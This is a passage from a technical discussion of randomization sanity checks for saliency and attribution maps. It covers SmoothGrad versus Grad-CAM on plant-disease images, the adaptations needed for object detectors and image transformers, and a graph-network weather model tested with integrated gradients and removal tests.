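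Once the whole network is random, the two methods are close, at 0.18 and 0.26. The study doesn't report how much these figures vary across random draws. Some correlations rise as more layers become random, for example from 0.75 to 0.81, which suggests the particular draw may matter. It would take several seeds to tell whether the difference in the bottom row is real.

The check matters most for another of the study's results. SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue in 61.6 percent of images, compared with 32.0 percent for Grad-CAM and about 15.6 percent for a random pixel. On its own, this result looks like good evidence that SmoothGrad shows the network using the lesions.

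Saini and colleagues had no expert markings, so they defined lesions by color, as the parts of a diseased leaf whose hue lay outside the healthy range. They note that such spots contrast with the rest of the leaf, so a method that responds to contrast would find them even if the network didn't use them. Grad-CAM was also at a disadvantage, because the peak of such a coarse map can easily miss a small spot. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead when measured by the share of the map's total that fell on lesions, at 21.7 to 20.0 percent.

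We still need to know how often SmoothGrad's highest score would fall on a lesion if the network were random. If 20 random networks all gave rates around 20 percent, the trained network's 61.6 percent would have to come from training. If they gave 55 percent, most of the apparent success would come from the images. An edge detector's hit rate would also be useful. The check needs to include more than apple leaves, because the lesion result covers 26 diseases.

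The study's removal tests are inconclusive. SmoothGrad did better on deletion (0.294 against 0.393, where lower is better), and Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.783 against 0.759). Saini and colleagues ran neither test with a random map, which they list among the study's limitations. They advise against showing SmoothGrad maps to growers as evidence of what the model learned. That advice is sensible until someone runs the controls, but the change in Grad-CAM's maps isn't a reason to trust them much more, because the method's formula practically guarantees it.

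### Detectors, transformers and graph networks

Object detectors return a list of boxes, each with class scores and coordinates. After randomization, the box around a particular dog may no longer be on the list, so the experimenter has to explain an output that exists in both networks, such as the class score of one fixed candidate box before the detector discards weak and overlapping candidates. The coordinates need their own maps because the left edge of a box may depend on different pixels than the class does. If separate final layers compute classes and coordinates, randomizing only the class layer is a useful control, because it should change the class maps but leave the coordinate maps unchanged.

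Image transformers usually work with patches, so a map may contain only a few hundred scores. Jeanneret and colleagues randomized their transformer, which has built-in saliency maps, from the deepest layers to the shallowest, and reported both the Pearson correlation and the rank correlation. When they randomized the classification layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation. The two can diverge when a few patches score far above the rest. If the same patch dominates both maps, the Pearson correlation stays close to 1 even if all the other patches change order. With so few scores, it is easy to report both correlations and show which patches account for the difference.

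*GNN-VIEW* had to change more of the procedure for its weather model, a graph network that passes information between neighboring points on the globe. The input has about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields, such as temperature at a given height and time. A forecast for one place depends mostly on nearby points, so nearly all attribution scores are close to zero. These shared near-zero values would inflate a rank correlation, so the researchers compared the maps using the Pearson correlation instead. They also ranked the fields by their share of the total attribution and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

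They randomized all the weights at once, with five seeds. Integrated gradients maps from the trained model resembled those from random models less than the random models' maps resembled each other. This shows that the architecture produces a common pattern by itself and that training moved the maps away from it. Maps from the trained model had almost no spatial correlation with the input. But the ranking of the fields partly followed the size of the input values, so the method may simply have favored large inputs.

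To help decide this, the researchers ran a removal test. They replaced inputs with their training averages in the order given by the attributions, in random order, and in order of input size. A forecast has no class score that should fall, so they measured how far the predicted value moved in either direction. They never removed the target's own previous value at the same location, because a skip connection copies it straight to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful. The attributions were better than input size at predicting which fields changed the forecast, both for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 with especially large errors.

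The p-values for the randomization test come from comparisons across those 50 forecasts. They show that the difference holds for many forecasts, given these five random models. A test that ranked the trained model against the five random ones couldn't have produced a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17).
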